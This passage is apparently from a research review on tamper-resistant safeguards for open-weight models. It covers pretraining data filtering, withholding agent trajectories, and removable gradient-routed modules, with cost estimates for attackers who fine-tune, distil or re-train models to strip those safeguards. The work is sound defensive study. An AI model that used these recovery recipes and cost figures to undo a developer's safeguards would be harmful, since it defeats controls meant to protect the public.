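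Suppose a protected 32-billion-parameter model writes a billion tokens of code and explanations, and the attacker trains an agent of the same size on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, for a total of $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. At the GPU speed and price used in the TAR estimates, that is 570 GPU-hours, or about $1,100. The actual cost would be higher because generation is inefficient, and TaylorMLP's slowdown would multiply the cost of generation by four to nine. It is uncertain how much of the protected model's advantage a billion tokens would transfer. The student might learn to write better code without getting better at long tasks, or it might lose some of its agentic skill unless the attacker mixed in trajectories.

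Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work look to traditional security instead, including hardware that verifies what software it is running and encryption that permits only chosen computations. Yang and colleagues point out that current cryptographic methods for running a model without revealing its weights are orders of magnitude slower than running it normally. Even if these methods became fast enough, users could still train another model on the original model's answers.

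## Deep Ignorance and token filtering: leaving knowledge out of pretraining

The defences described so far alter a finished model, and attackers have mostly found easy ways to undo the changes. A developer can instead remove unwanted material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text about dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards tested, which is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard in open weights can last.

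### The Deep Ignorance filter

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, far too many for a large model to read closely. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered in two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", picks out suspicious documents. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the terms from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, and the researchers dropped those that were also common in general biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data.
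2. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads what the blocklist flags and decides whether to remove it. The expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, so another model rewrote many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content elsewhere.

In a test on varied documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, or 8.4% of pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of pretraining but uses the classifier in the final stage, which covers 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. In that stage, the weak filter removed 5.0% of documents and the strong filter removed 9.4%.

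Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the training compute. The project pretrained its models, which were small by current standards, under a $476,000 compute contract.

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with the filtered models repeating a little of the permitted text to reach that total. Before testing what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP-Bio, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

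| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, and their general ability hardly changed. However, the unfiltered model did not know much biology either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the original benchmark, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%.

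### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. For comparison, they gave the unfiltered model a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains small added weights to push activations on forbidden text toward right angles with their original direction. The filtered models resisted best in every tampering test except an attack on the model's internal activations with the answer options shown.

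Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, much as ten harmless examples had nearly undone RMU, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. A company that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own documents would be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This slowed some attacks slightly, but in other tests it raised the model's score on dangerous biology. They suspect the fake papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

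An attack of this length took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at SERA's price per GPU-hour. In the ICLR version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concede that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder. Assembling papers on real weapons work might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, whereas agent builders can use public trajectories.

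### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions about biological threats, each from the abstract of a different paper. The closed-book version of the test gave the model only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book version.

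This is unsurprising, because the filter removed facts about viruses but not the ability to read. An attacker could supply the facts through a search tool, as Chen and colleagues did with unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with such a tool could also read the papers themselves, so the model would add little. That argument is weaker when the model is a capable agent, because it can find and combine hundreds of papers faster than a person can.

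Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test, because once an attacker has removed the circuit breaking, the model can again use information in the prompt.

### Recovery in 126 steps

The strongly filtered model did much worse in Rosati and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, where it reached 60% on WMDP-Bio in 126 steps at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. At $10^{-5}$, it had reached only 47.6% when the attack ended at 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between these two, so a higher learning rate is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

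The attacks also used different data. Rosati and colleagues trained the model on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio itself and tested it on 255 others. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover about 750 questions, less than one pass through the set. Some of the training questions probably overlapped with the test questions, and the model could also have learned patterns in how the benchmark's correct answers are written. Practice with multiple-choice questions from other subjects would not have been enough. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 of them, its biology score rose by only two points.

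The 60% target is also higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored on the full benchmark, so the attack did more than restore what the filter had removed. It is hard to say how much the filter slowed the attack, because the unprotected Llama model, which reached the target much sooner, is better trained and started with a higher score. A fair control would be a model trained the same way as the filtered one but on unfiltered data.

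Even with these reservations, the result shows that a model's resistance to one kind of training data is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Papers teach the background to a question, while questions with answers teach exactly what the test rewards. Agent trajectories are closer to questions with answers because they demonstrate the behavior the attacker wants. For agency, 126 steps may therefore be a better estimate of resistance than 10,000.

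### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They built partly on the observation that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Their own models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

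To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or activated one and was next to a token already marked. Processing the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran that instead.

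They then trained the language models with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model therefore never learns to predict medical tokens. In the first version, called loss masking, it still sees them as context for the words that follow. This keeps sentences whole, but the model may learn something about a medical term from the way other words depend on it. The second version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

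Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores outside medicine stayed about the same, except for a slight fall in biology. In a separate test on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering could reduce medical ability as much as document filtering did, while reducing biology ability less.

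### Compute slowdown

To measure how much a filter removes, Rathi and Radford used compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ reaches a loss of $L$ on medical text, the slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

where $C_0(L)$ is the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size when developers balance size and data. By that rule, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model of 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered one as well as an ordinary model of 330 million.

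These figures describe how little the released model knows. An attacker would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much compute to teach it. Rathi and Radford separately measured how hard that is by fine-tuning the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They used the learning rate that worked fastest for each model.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
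|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Document filtering did only slightly better than unlearning here, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The subject may explain part of the difference. Medical facts appear in news stories, novels and advice columns, so a document filter probably misses more medical text than virology text. The attacker also had a different target here, which was to match the unfiltered model on ordinary medical text and not just on a quiz.

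Token filtering's largest advantage over unlearning in this test is a factor of 13 in tokens, which is still modest in money. If removing agentic skill from pretraining raised SERA's $2,000 cost by the same factor, it would cost $26,000. This estimate is rough because the table compares token filtering with RMU, not with an undefended model.

### Why absence lasts longer than suppression

An attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model only has to undo whatever suppresses the knowledge, and one change can release all of it at once, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments. If the knowledge was never in the weights, the attacker has to supply each fact.

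The loss during fine-tuning shows whether a model lacks knowledge or only suppresses it. Rathi and Radford's RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so it looked more ignorant. But its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as training began, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. The absence of knowledge also explains why the models that Lee and colleagues distilled into fresh networks were robust.

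The slowdown from filtering also grew with scale. Suppose the unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls with compute as $A\,C^{-a}$ and the filtered model's as $B\,C^{-b}$. Filtering makes $b$ smaller than $a$, because the filtered model gets less medical knowledge out of each increase in training. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

$$S = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,1 - b/a}$$

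If $b$ is half of $a$, increasing compute 100-fold makes the slowdown 10 times as large. If the filtered model learned no medicine, $b$ would be zero and the slowdown would become 100 times as large. Much of this growth comes from the unfiltered model getting better at medicine, so a larger filtered model can have a bigger slowdown than a small one and still know more medicine.

Scale also helps the attacker, because as the models grew, fine-tuning needed a smaller share of the original pretraining compute to undo each safeguard tested. The share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage over RMU increased. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few more in its prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the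 open models that people turn into agents.

The filter also has to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, though this somewhat weakens the model on permitted subjects. Gradient routing, which steers unwanted knowledge into a removable part of the network during training, is partly an attempt to tolerate labeling errors.

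### Skills made from permitted parts

Filtering has worked less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier project, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and tried to make both comply with harmful requests. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was much easier to corrupt with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but may not work for what they call propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact.

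Agency seems to involve both propensities, such as continuing towards a goal after a setback, and skills, such as recovering from a failed command. Neither depends on a short list of facts. Finding the right text to remove would also be hard with Rathi and Radford's method, because their classifier looks for tokens about a subject, and they acknowledge that a token can improve an ability without being about that ability. A page on sorting algorithms or a recipe with a fallback for missing ingredients might make a model a slightly better agent, but no sensible filter would remove either.

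RL widens this difference. A reward can indicate that a model's answer about a virus was wrong, but the model can find the right answer only by guessing. An agent that runs a command and reads the error message gets new information from the computer. It can learn by trial and error that checking its work improves its results, even if it never read this in a document.

A developer can leave every recorded agent run out of pretraining, but the model will still learn to write commands, interpret errors and follow a plan, because a coding tool needs all three skills. Whether leaving out those runs removes agency the way filtering removes virology knowledge depends on how much an attacker must teach the model before it can use those skills together.

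## Leaving agent trajectories and execution traces out of training

Agent trajectories are easier to keep out of a model's training data than virology, because ordinary pretraining text contains hardly any. Developers add most of a coding model's trajectories on purpose, during midtraining and post-training. Leaving them out takes almost no effort, but anyone who downloads the model can still train it on them.

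The studies below were attempts to build better agents, and none withheld trajectories as a safeguard. Some trained a copy of the model without trajectories to measure how much trajectories help. Those comparisons also show roughly how much an attacker would lose by starting from a model trained without them.

### What a filter would remove and what it would leave

Agent trajectories are the obvious data to remove. Singhal and colleagues had about 39 billion tokens of trajectories for midtraining NVIDIA's Nemotron models, after setting aside the best for supervised fine-tuning. Most are easy to recognise by their format. In an early snapshot of the collection, four tool names, including "bash" and "keystrokes", accounted for about two thirds of all tool calls. But 17% of the trajectories had only one model turn, and some of those might look like ordinary chat.

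A stricter filter would also remove execution traces, the records a computer produces when it builds or runs code. Build and automated test logs made up only 1.2% of the midtraining mixture, and Singhal and colleagues did not test them separately. Another of their experiments suggests that models learn more from an agent's actions than from the computer's replies. Training a model to predict both the actions and the replies in its trajectories lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified after SFT from 37.8% to 27.5%.

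Much of the remaining training data would still resemble agent work. NVIDIA's 12.1 million pull requests include, where available, review comments and successive versions of a patch, so one document can show a programmer proposing a fix, learning what is wrong with it and trying again. Tutorials and forum posts contain shell sessions with commands and their output.

Removing this material as well would damage the coding tool. In one test, a model must work out a file's final state from the full history of changes to it. After 10 billion tokens of midtraining, half of them on code changes, a Lightning model got 29.8% of the files exactly right. Trained without the code changes, it got 1.3%.

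### How much trajectories help before fine-tuning

In the Lightning experiment, the copy midtrained with trajectories scored three points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the copy midtrained without them, after the same SFT. Both scores used the OpenHands scaffold. Singhal and colleagues also tested five other scaffolds, and the average score across all six was 59.8% with trajectories, 49.9% without them and 48.1% without midtraining. Trajectories account for most of the benefit of midtraining, though they made up a tenth of the mixture.

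The wider gap matters to a company that has to use a particular scaffold, but an attacker can choose the best one. With OpenHands, leaving out the trajectories lowered the score by only three points. Each comparison is a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

Two other projects ran similar comparisons, giving the same post-training to copies of a model with and without an extra stage of training on agent data. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, built a web-research agent called AgentFounder by training a Qwen3 base model on 300 billion tokens of agent-related data before SFT. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter Tencent model with a midtraining stage built around trajectories.

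| Model | Test | Without trajectories | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Lightning | SWE-bench Verified, six scaffolds | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| AgentFounder | BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| AgentFounder | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Youtu-LLM | SWE-bench Verified | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Youtu-LLM | GAIA | 31.1% | 33.9% |

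The AgentFounder figures come from one of three SFT datasets. With the other two, the gaps on BrowseComp were 4.5 and 14.3 points. The AgentFounder and Youtu-LLM comparisons probably overstate the effect of trajectories, because the weaker copy in each missed a whole stage of training. On a function-calling test, Youtu-LLM scored slightly higher without that stage (59.3%) than with it (58.0%).

A filter that looked for alternating actions and observations would also miss much of AgentFounder's data, which consists of questions paired with a plan and a first tool call. A language model wrote these plans and calls without running any tool. Training on 50 billion tokens of this kind of data raised the BrowseComp score from 26.9% to 31.4%. A mixture of the same size that also included data built from real trajectories did no better on that test.

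### What 100 billion tokens cost an attacker

At the GPU speed and price assumed for TAR, the 100 billion tokens of SFT behind the Lightning scores would cost only about $8,000. Lightning uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so this training takes about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 4,000 GPU-hours. The real cost might be several times higher, because models of this type and very long sequences use GPUs less efficiently. The same training would cost about $85,000 for a model that used all of its 32 billion parameters for every token.

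Most of this is needed to turn any base model into a good agent. Singhal and colleagues also report scores after a shorter run of 33 billion tokens, which we can compare with scores after the full SFT to see how much the missing trajectories add.

| Test | With trajectories, 33 billion | Without, 33 billion | Without, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.9% | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.8% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
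| Terminal-Bench | 20.1% | 19.8% | 18.5% |

On the two SWE-bench tests, tripling the amount of SFT more than made up for the missing trajectories. For Lightning, the extra 67 billion tokens would cost about $5,400 on the same assumptions. More SFT did not help on Terminal-Bench, but that test has only 89 tasks and its scores are noisy.

An attacker might spend even less by training the model on the omitted trajectories before SFT. The trajectories made up about 10 billion tokens of the midtraining run and would cost around $800 to process.

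The loss might be larger on harder work. Midtraining on 280 billion tokens raised the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super's score after full SFT from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks written from scratch. No copy was midtrained without trajectories, so their share of the gain is unknown. It is also unclear whether RL would close such gaps. In a 20-step trial on Lightning, the midtrained copy kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, but Singhal and colleagues consider the trial too short to measure what RL adds.

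### Base models that act as agents without further training

Some base models can already act as agents before any post-training. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tested this with a method called ASAP, which presents an agent's run as a document for the model to continue:

1. The document starts with the task and the first three steps of a run by another, post-trained model. These steps show the format and may point to relevant files, but they do not contain the fix.
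2. The base model continues the text, writing its thoughts under a heading and then a command between tags.
3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the document and has the model continue, for up to 30 steps.
4. If the model submits without editing anything, or keeps repeating a command, the scaffold adds one hint. If the problem recurs, the run ends.

Six open base models solved between 7.1% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified this way, with no change to their weights. Some of that success came from the borrowed steps. On a sample of 100 tasks, the two strongest models solved more with the three steps than with none. Qwen3.5-35B went from 24% to 33%, and MiMo-V2.5 from 28% to 42%.

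The format mattered more. When the scaffold used JSON, a rigid data format common in tool calls, Qwen3.5-35B solved only 4.3% of the same sample. A developer who tested a base model only with JSON might wrongly conclude that it could not act as an agent.

Qin and colleagues do not report whether the six models had trajectories in their training data, but they do for a 30-billion-parameter model of their own, which they tested throughout pretraining. By the end of the second stage, the model had trained on general text, questions and answers, and instructions, but no trajectories, and it solved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified. The third stage introduced trajectories, and the score rose to 27.30%.

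This is weaker evidence for filtering than it appears, because the third stage also lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and involved more training overall. An agent's run can easily exceed 8,000 tokens, so the earlier model had to work beyond the length it had trained on. A copy trained at the longer length without trajectories would separate these causes, but Qin and colleagues did not train one.

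Their records of the runs give a better idea of what the third stage taught:

| Share of turns or runs | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in a valid form | 97.1% | remained high |
| Runs that produced a usable patch | 36.3% | 63.9% |
| Runs that solved the task | 10.2% | 27.3% |

The model could thus call tools correctly before it had trained on any trajectories. After that training, it edited and tested code more often and got stuck in loops less often. Filtering out trajectories might therefore leave a model that can run commands but often fails to finish the job.

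RL may be able to improve even a poor agent. Qwen3-30B's base model succeeded in only 7.4% of attempts, but it solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once in eight tries and none of them all eight times. GRPO with eight attempts per task would therefore get a training signal from nearly a quarter of the tasks without a warm start. An attacker could begin with those tasks and drop the rest.

A model that starts out weaker at agent tasks can stay behind after light fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on four of the base models with the same 70,000 examples. Qwen3-30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6%, while the newer Qwen3.5-35B rose from 34.2% to 37.5%. These models differ in much more than any trajectories they may have trained on, so the remaining gap cannot all be treated as evidence for filtering.

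### Small numbers of trajectories

A model trained for a fixed workflow might be the closest thing to a tool-only coding model. In such a workflow, ordinary software splits a bug fix into separate questions, such as which file is faulty and what edit would fix it. The model answers each question but never decides what to do next. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model for this workflow and then measured how easily it became an agent.

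Kimi-Dev is the Qwen2.5-72B base model after about 150 billion tokens of midtraining, followed by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning on code edits. In a fixed workflow, it solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one candidate patch and one test per task, and 60.4% with 40 of each.

To turn Kimi-Dev into an agent, Yang and colleagues used 5,016 public trajectories from the SWE-smith project, all recorded from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After SFT on these, Kimi-Dev solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent, about as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also varied the amount of SFT and compared Kimi-Dev with the original base model. The base model needed about 400 million tokens of trajectories to reach its best score, and Kimi-Dev matched that score with about 8 million, or one forty-eighth as many. On the TAR assumptions, this training would cost $800 for the base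 model and $16 for Kimi-Dev.

This is a problem for a tool-only release, because the training that made Kimi-Dev better at answering separate questions about code also seems to have made it much easier to convert into an agent. Its long reasoning also carried over to agentic work. After SFT on the trajectories, Kimi-Dev kept solving more tasks beyond 70 turns, while the original base model levelled off at around 50.

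However, Kimi-Dev is an imperfect example of a model without agentic data, because about half of its midtraining tokens came from synthetic text with reasoning and agentic patterns (20 billion tokens, repeated four times). A model trained without this text might be slower to convert into an agent, but the size of the effect is unknown because Yang and colleagues did not midtrain a copy without it.

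After SFT on all the trajectories, the original base model succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts over three runs of the 500 tasks, compared with 718 for Kimi-Dev. So an attacker who skipped the midtraining could still get about four fifths of the performance for less than $1,000. By contrast, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology papers, not much less than the 400 million tokens of trajectories used here.

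In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter open-weight model, on only 78 trajectories averaging 42,400 tokens. Its score on the ten tasks of AgencyBench rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The researchers conclude that agency comes from a few carefully chosen demonstrations, not from large amounts of data.

The experiment is weak evidence about a filtered model because, as Su and colleagues point out, GLM-4.5 had already trained on synthetic agent trajectories. The training examples also resembled the test. Xiao and colleagues recorded them in the same command-line program they used for testing, and the paper's sample user request, a five-stage board game build, closely matches one of the ten test tasks. Without that program, the model's average score on other benchmarks rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. The 78 trajectories evidently improved an existing agent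 at a particular kind of work, but a model without agentic training would probably need more.

### Reasoning habits that RL depends on

A developer might hope to block RL by leaving out something more basic than trajectories. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why some models keep improving under RL while others stall. They identified four helpful habits:

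- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

*Primitives and Paths* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that continued pretraining on text rich in such habits let a model that had stalled under RL keep improving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar finding from the OctoThinker project. The same GRPO recipe greatly improved a Qwen model's reasoning but failed completely on a Llama model, whose midtraining had contained much less reasoning.

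RL can therefore fail when earlier training lacks the right material. Habits such as backtracking and verification matter to agents as well. After a failed test, Qwen3.5-35B's base model made a valid new edit in 32% of cases, compared with 64% for the post-trained version, though Qin and colleagues tested the two in different scaffolds. If a developer could suppress these habits, the model would rarely recover from its mistakes.

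But a good coding tool needs the same habits. A programmer who asks why a test fails wants the model to check its explanation and drop it if it is wrong. Models learn these habits from text such as worked mathematics and debugging discussions, and a developer who removed that text would make the tool worse at reasoning.

The filter would also have to be very thorough, because a few examples that slipped through might be enough for RL to build on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which the researchers controlled exactly what each model trained on. RL could extend a skill to an unfamiliar context after only minimal exposure to that context in pretraining, although some exposure was necessary. The experiments used artificial reasoning tasks, so the threshold for agents may be different.

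An attacker can also supply the missing habits after release. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) cites work in which training on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematics and worked reasoning made Llama respond to RL as well as Qwen. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens would cost roughly $43,000, on the same assumptions as before. That is far more than putting trajectories back would cost. The paper's own method suggests a cheaper way, because it finds where a model fails during RL and retrieves pretraining text that addresses those failures, so the attacker would not have to retrain on everything.

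### Putting the trajectories back

Attackers could easily find trajectories. Besides SERA's 200,000 and the SWE-smith set, Xiao and colleagues used three other collections from Hugging Face, covering programming and web research. Anyone who wants trajectories for different tasks can run an existing open agent on those tasks and keep the successful attempts.

Not every collection helps. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on the three public ones, its AgencyBench score rose slightly with one and fell with the other two:

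| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.1% |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2% |
| AFM web agent | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| AFM code agent | 10,000 | 47.8% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |

An attacker who picked a collection at random could waste a training run or even make the model worse. But runs of this size are inexpensive enough to repeat, and the SWE-smith trajectories worked well on Kimi-Dev without further data collection.

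Withholding trajectories is still worth doing in a tool-only release. It takes the developer little effort, and a coding tool would probably keep most of its value because pull requests and code changes stay in the training data. It also avoids the main weakness of unlearning and of locks against RL, because the model has no trained agent behavior for a few examples to bring out. People who only put the model in a scaffold would get a worse agent, and those who fine-tune it would have to train longer or accept a somewhat lower score.

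Leaving trajectories out of training only slightly delays someone who wants to turn the model into an agent, because trajectories are plentiful and models learn from them quickly. Filtering out virology data works better, partly because an attacker has to find and teach the model a large number of separate facts. An agent builder has to teach the model to use skills it already has, and a few thousand examples can teach much of this. To make the conversion much harder, a developer would probably also have to weaken the model's coding and reasoning skills, and then few people would want to use it.

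## GRAM and gradient routing: removable modules

Most developers want an agent to sell, and a developer that leaves agent trajectories out of training won't have one. Training separate models for sale and for open release would roughly double the cost. It would be cheaper to train one model on everything but confine what it learns from trajectories to a separate group of weights. The developer would keep the complete model on its own servers and publish a copy without that group. Researchers have built removable modules like this for subjects such as virology and, in October 2026, for a behaviour that a model learned through RL, but nobody has built one for agency.

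### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which weights a given text can change. Training computes gradients by working backwards through the network from the error, and gradient routing blocks some of the paths. If a layer produces an activation $a$, the method replaces it with

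$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a)$$

The developer sets the mask $m$ for each text. The function sg, short for stop-gradient, keeps the value of $a$ but blocks the gradient. Since $a'$ always equals $a$, the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction. The derivative of $a'$ with respect to $a$ is $m$, so with a mask of 0 the text cannot train earlier weights through this activation.

Cloud and colleagues remove a capability by adding spare neurons before training, routing the unwanted text to them, and deleting those neurons at the end. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed just 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons at first raised the loss by 1.9 on ordinary web text and by 1.7 on virology papers. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a little retraining on two virology examples, the loss on virology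 was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 on web text.

The loss on virology text stayed almost as high when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation. They call this effect absorption. Once the spare neurons specialise in virology, they help to predict other virology text too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. A data filter has no such effect, because the whole model learns from any page the filter misses. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering did when some of the unwanted stories had no label. With complete labels, the filtered model resisted retraining best.

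### SGTM: relearning and mislabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the units that let a token draw on earlier ones) in every layer for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label:

- Text labelled as unwanted runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved weights.
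- Text labelled as safe runs through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, which trains the rest to work without them.
- Unlabelled text runs through the whole model and updates everything.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They deleted the reserved weights, then fine-tuned the model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did.

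| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token training set, or about 137 million tokens, and the attacker had to supply about two thirds as much, 92 million tokens. Some of this resistance comes from SGTM making the model slightly worse at everything, a loss equivalent to 5–6% of the training compute. Shilov and colleagues also compared SGTM with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability. In that comparison, the later part of SGTM's recovery looked like that of the weaker filter. At the GPU speed and price used for TAR, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 92 million tokens would cost only about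 $80, though a larger model might need a different number of tokens.

SGTM works well even when some labels are missing. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more knowledge of biology than either filter and preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the stricter one.

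### Two batches through a GRAM layer

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested removable modules at larger sizes. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps this block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each removable domain:

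$$h_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{in})$$

Here $h_{in}$ is the signal entering the block, $E_1$ is the core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, and the core is always on.

When a batch of virology papers reaches the layer, the core and the virology module both process $h_{in}$, and the layer outputs the sum of their results. The modules for other domains stay off. The gradients always update the virology module, but they update the core only with probability $p_{as}$, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. When they update the core, they also update everything else the domains share, such as the attention heads.

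A batch of ordinary web pages usually passes through and updates only the core. With probability $p_{cr}$, GRAM also switches on one randomly chosen module and updates both. This trains the core to work with or without a module. Before publishing the model, the developer deletes the modules, so the layer outputs only $E_1(h_{in})$.

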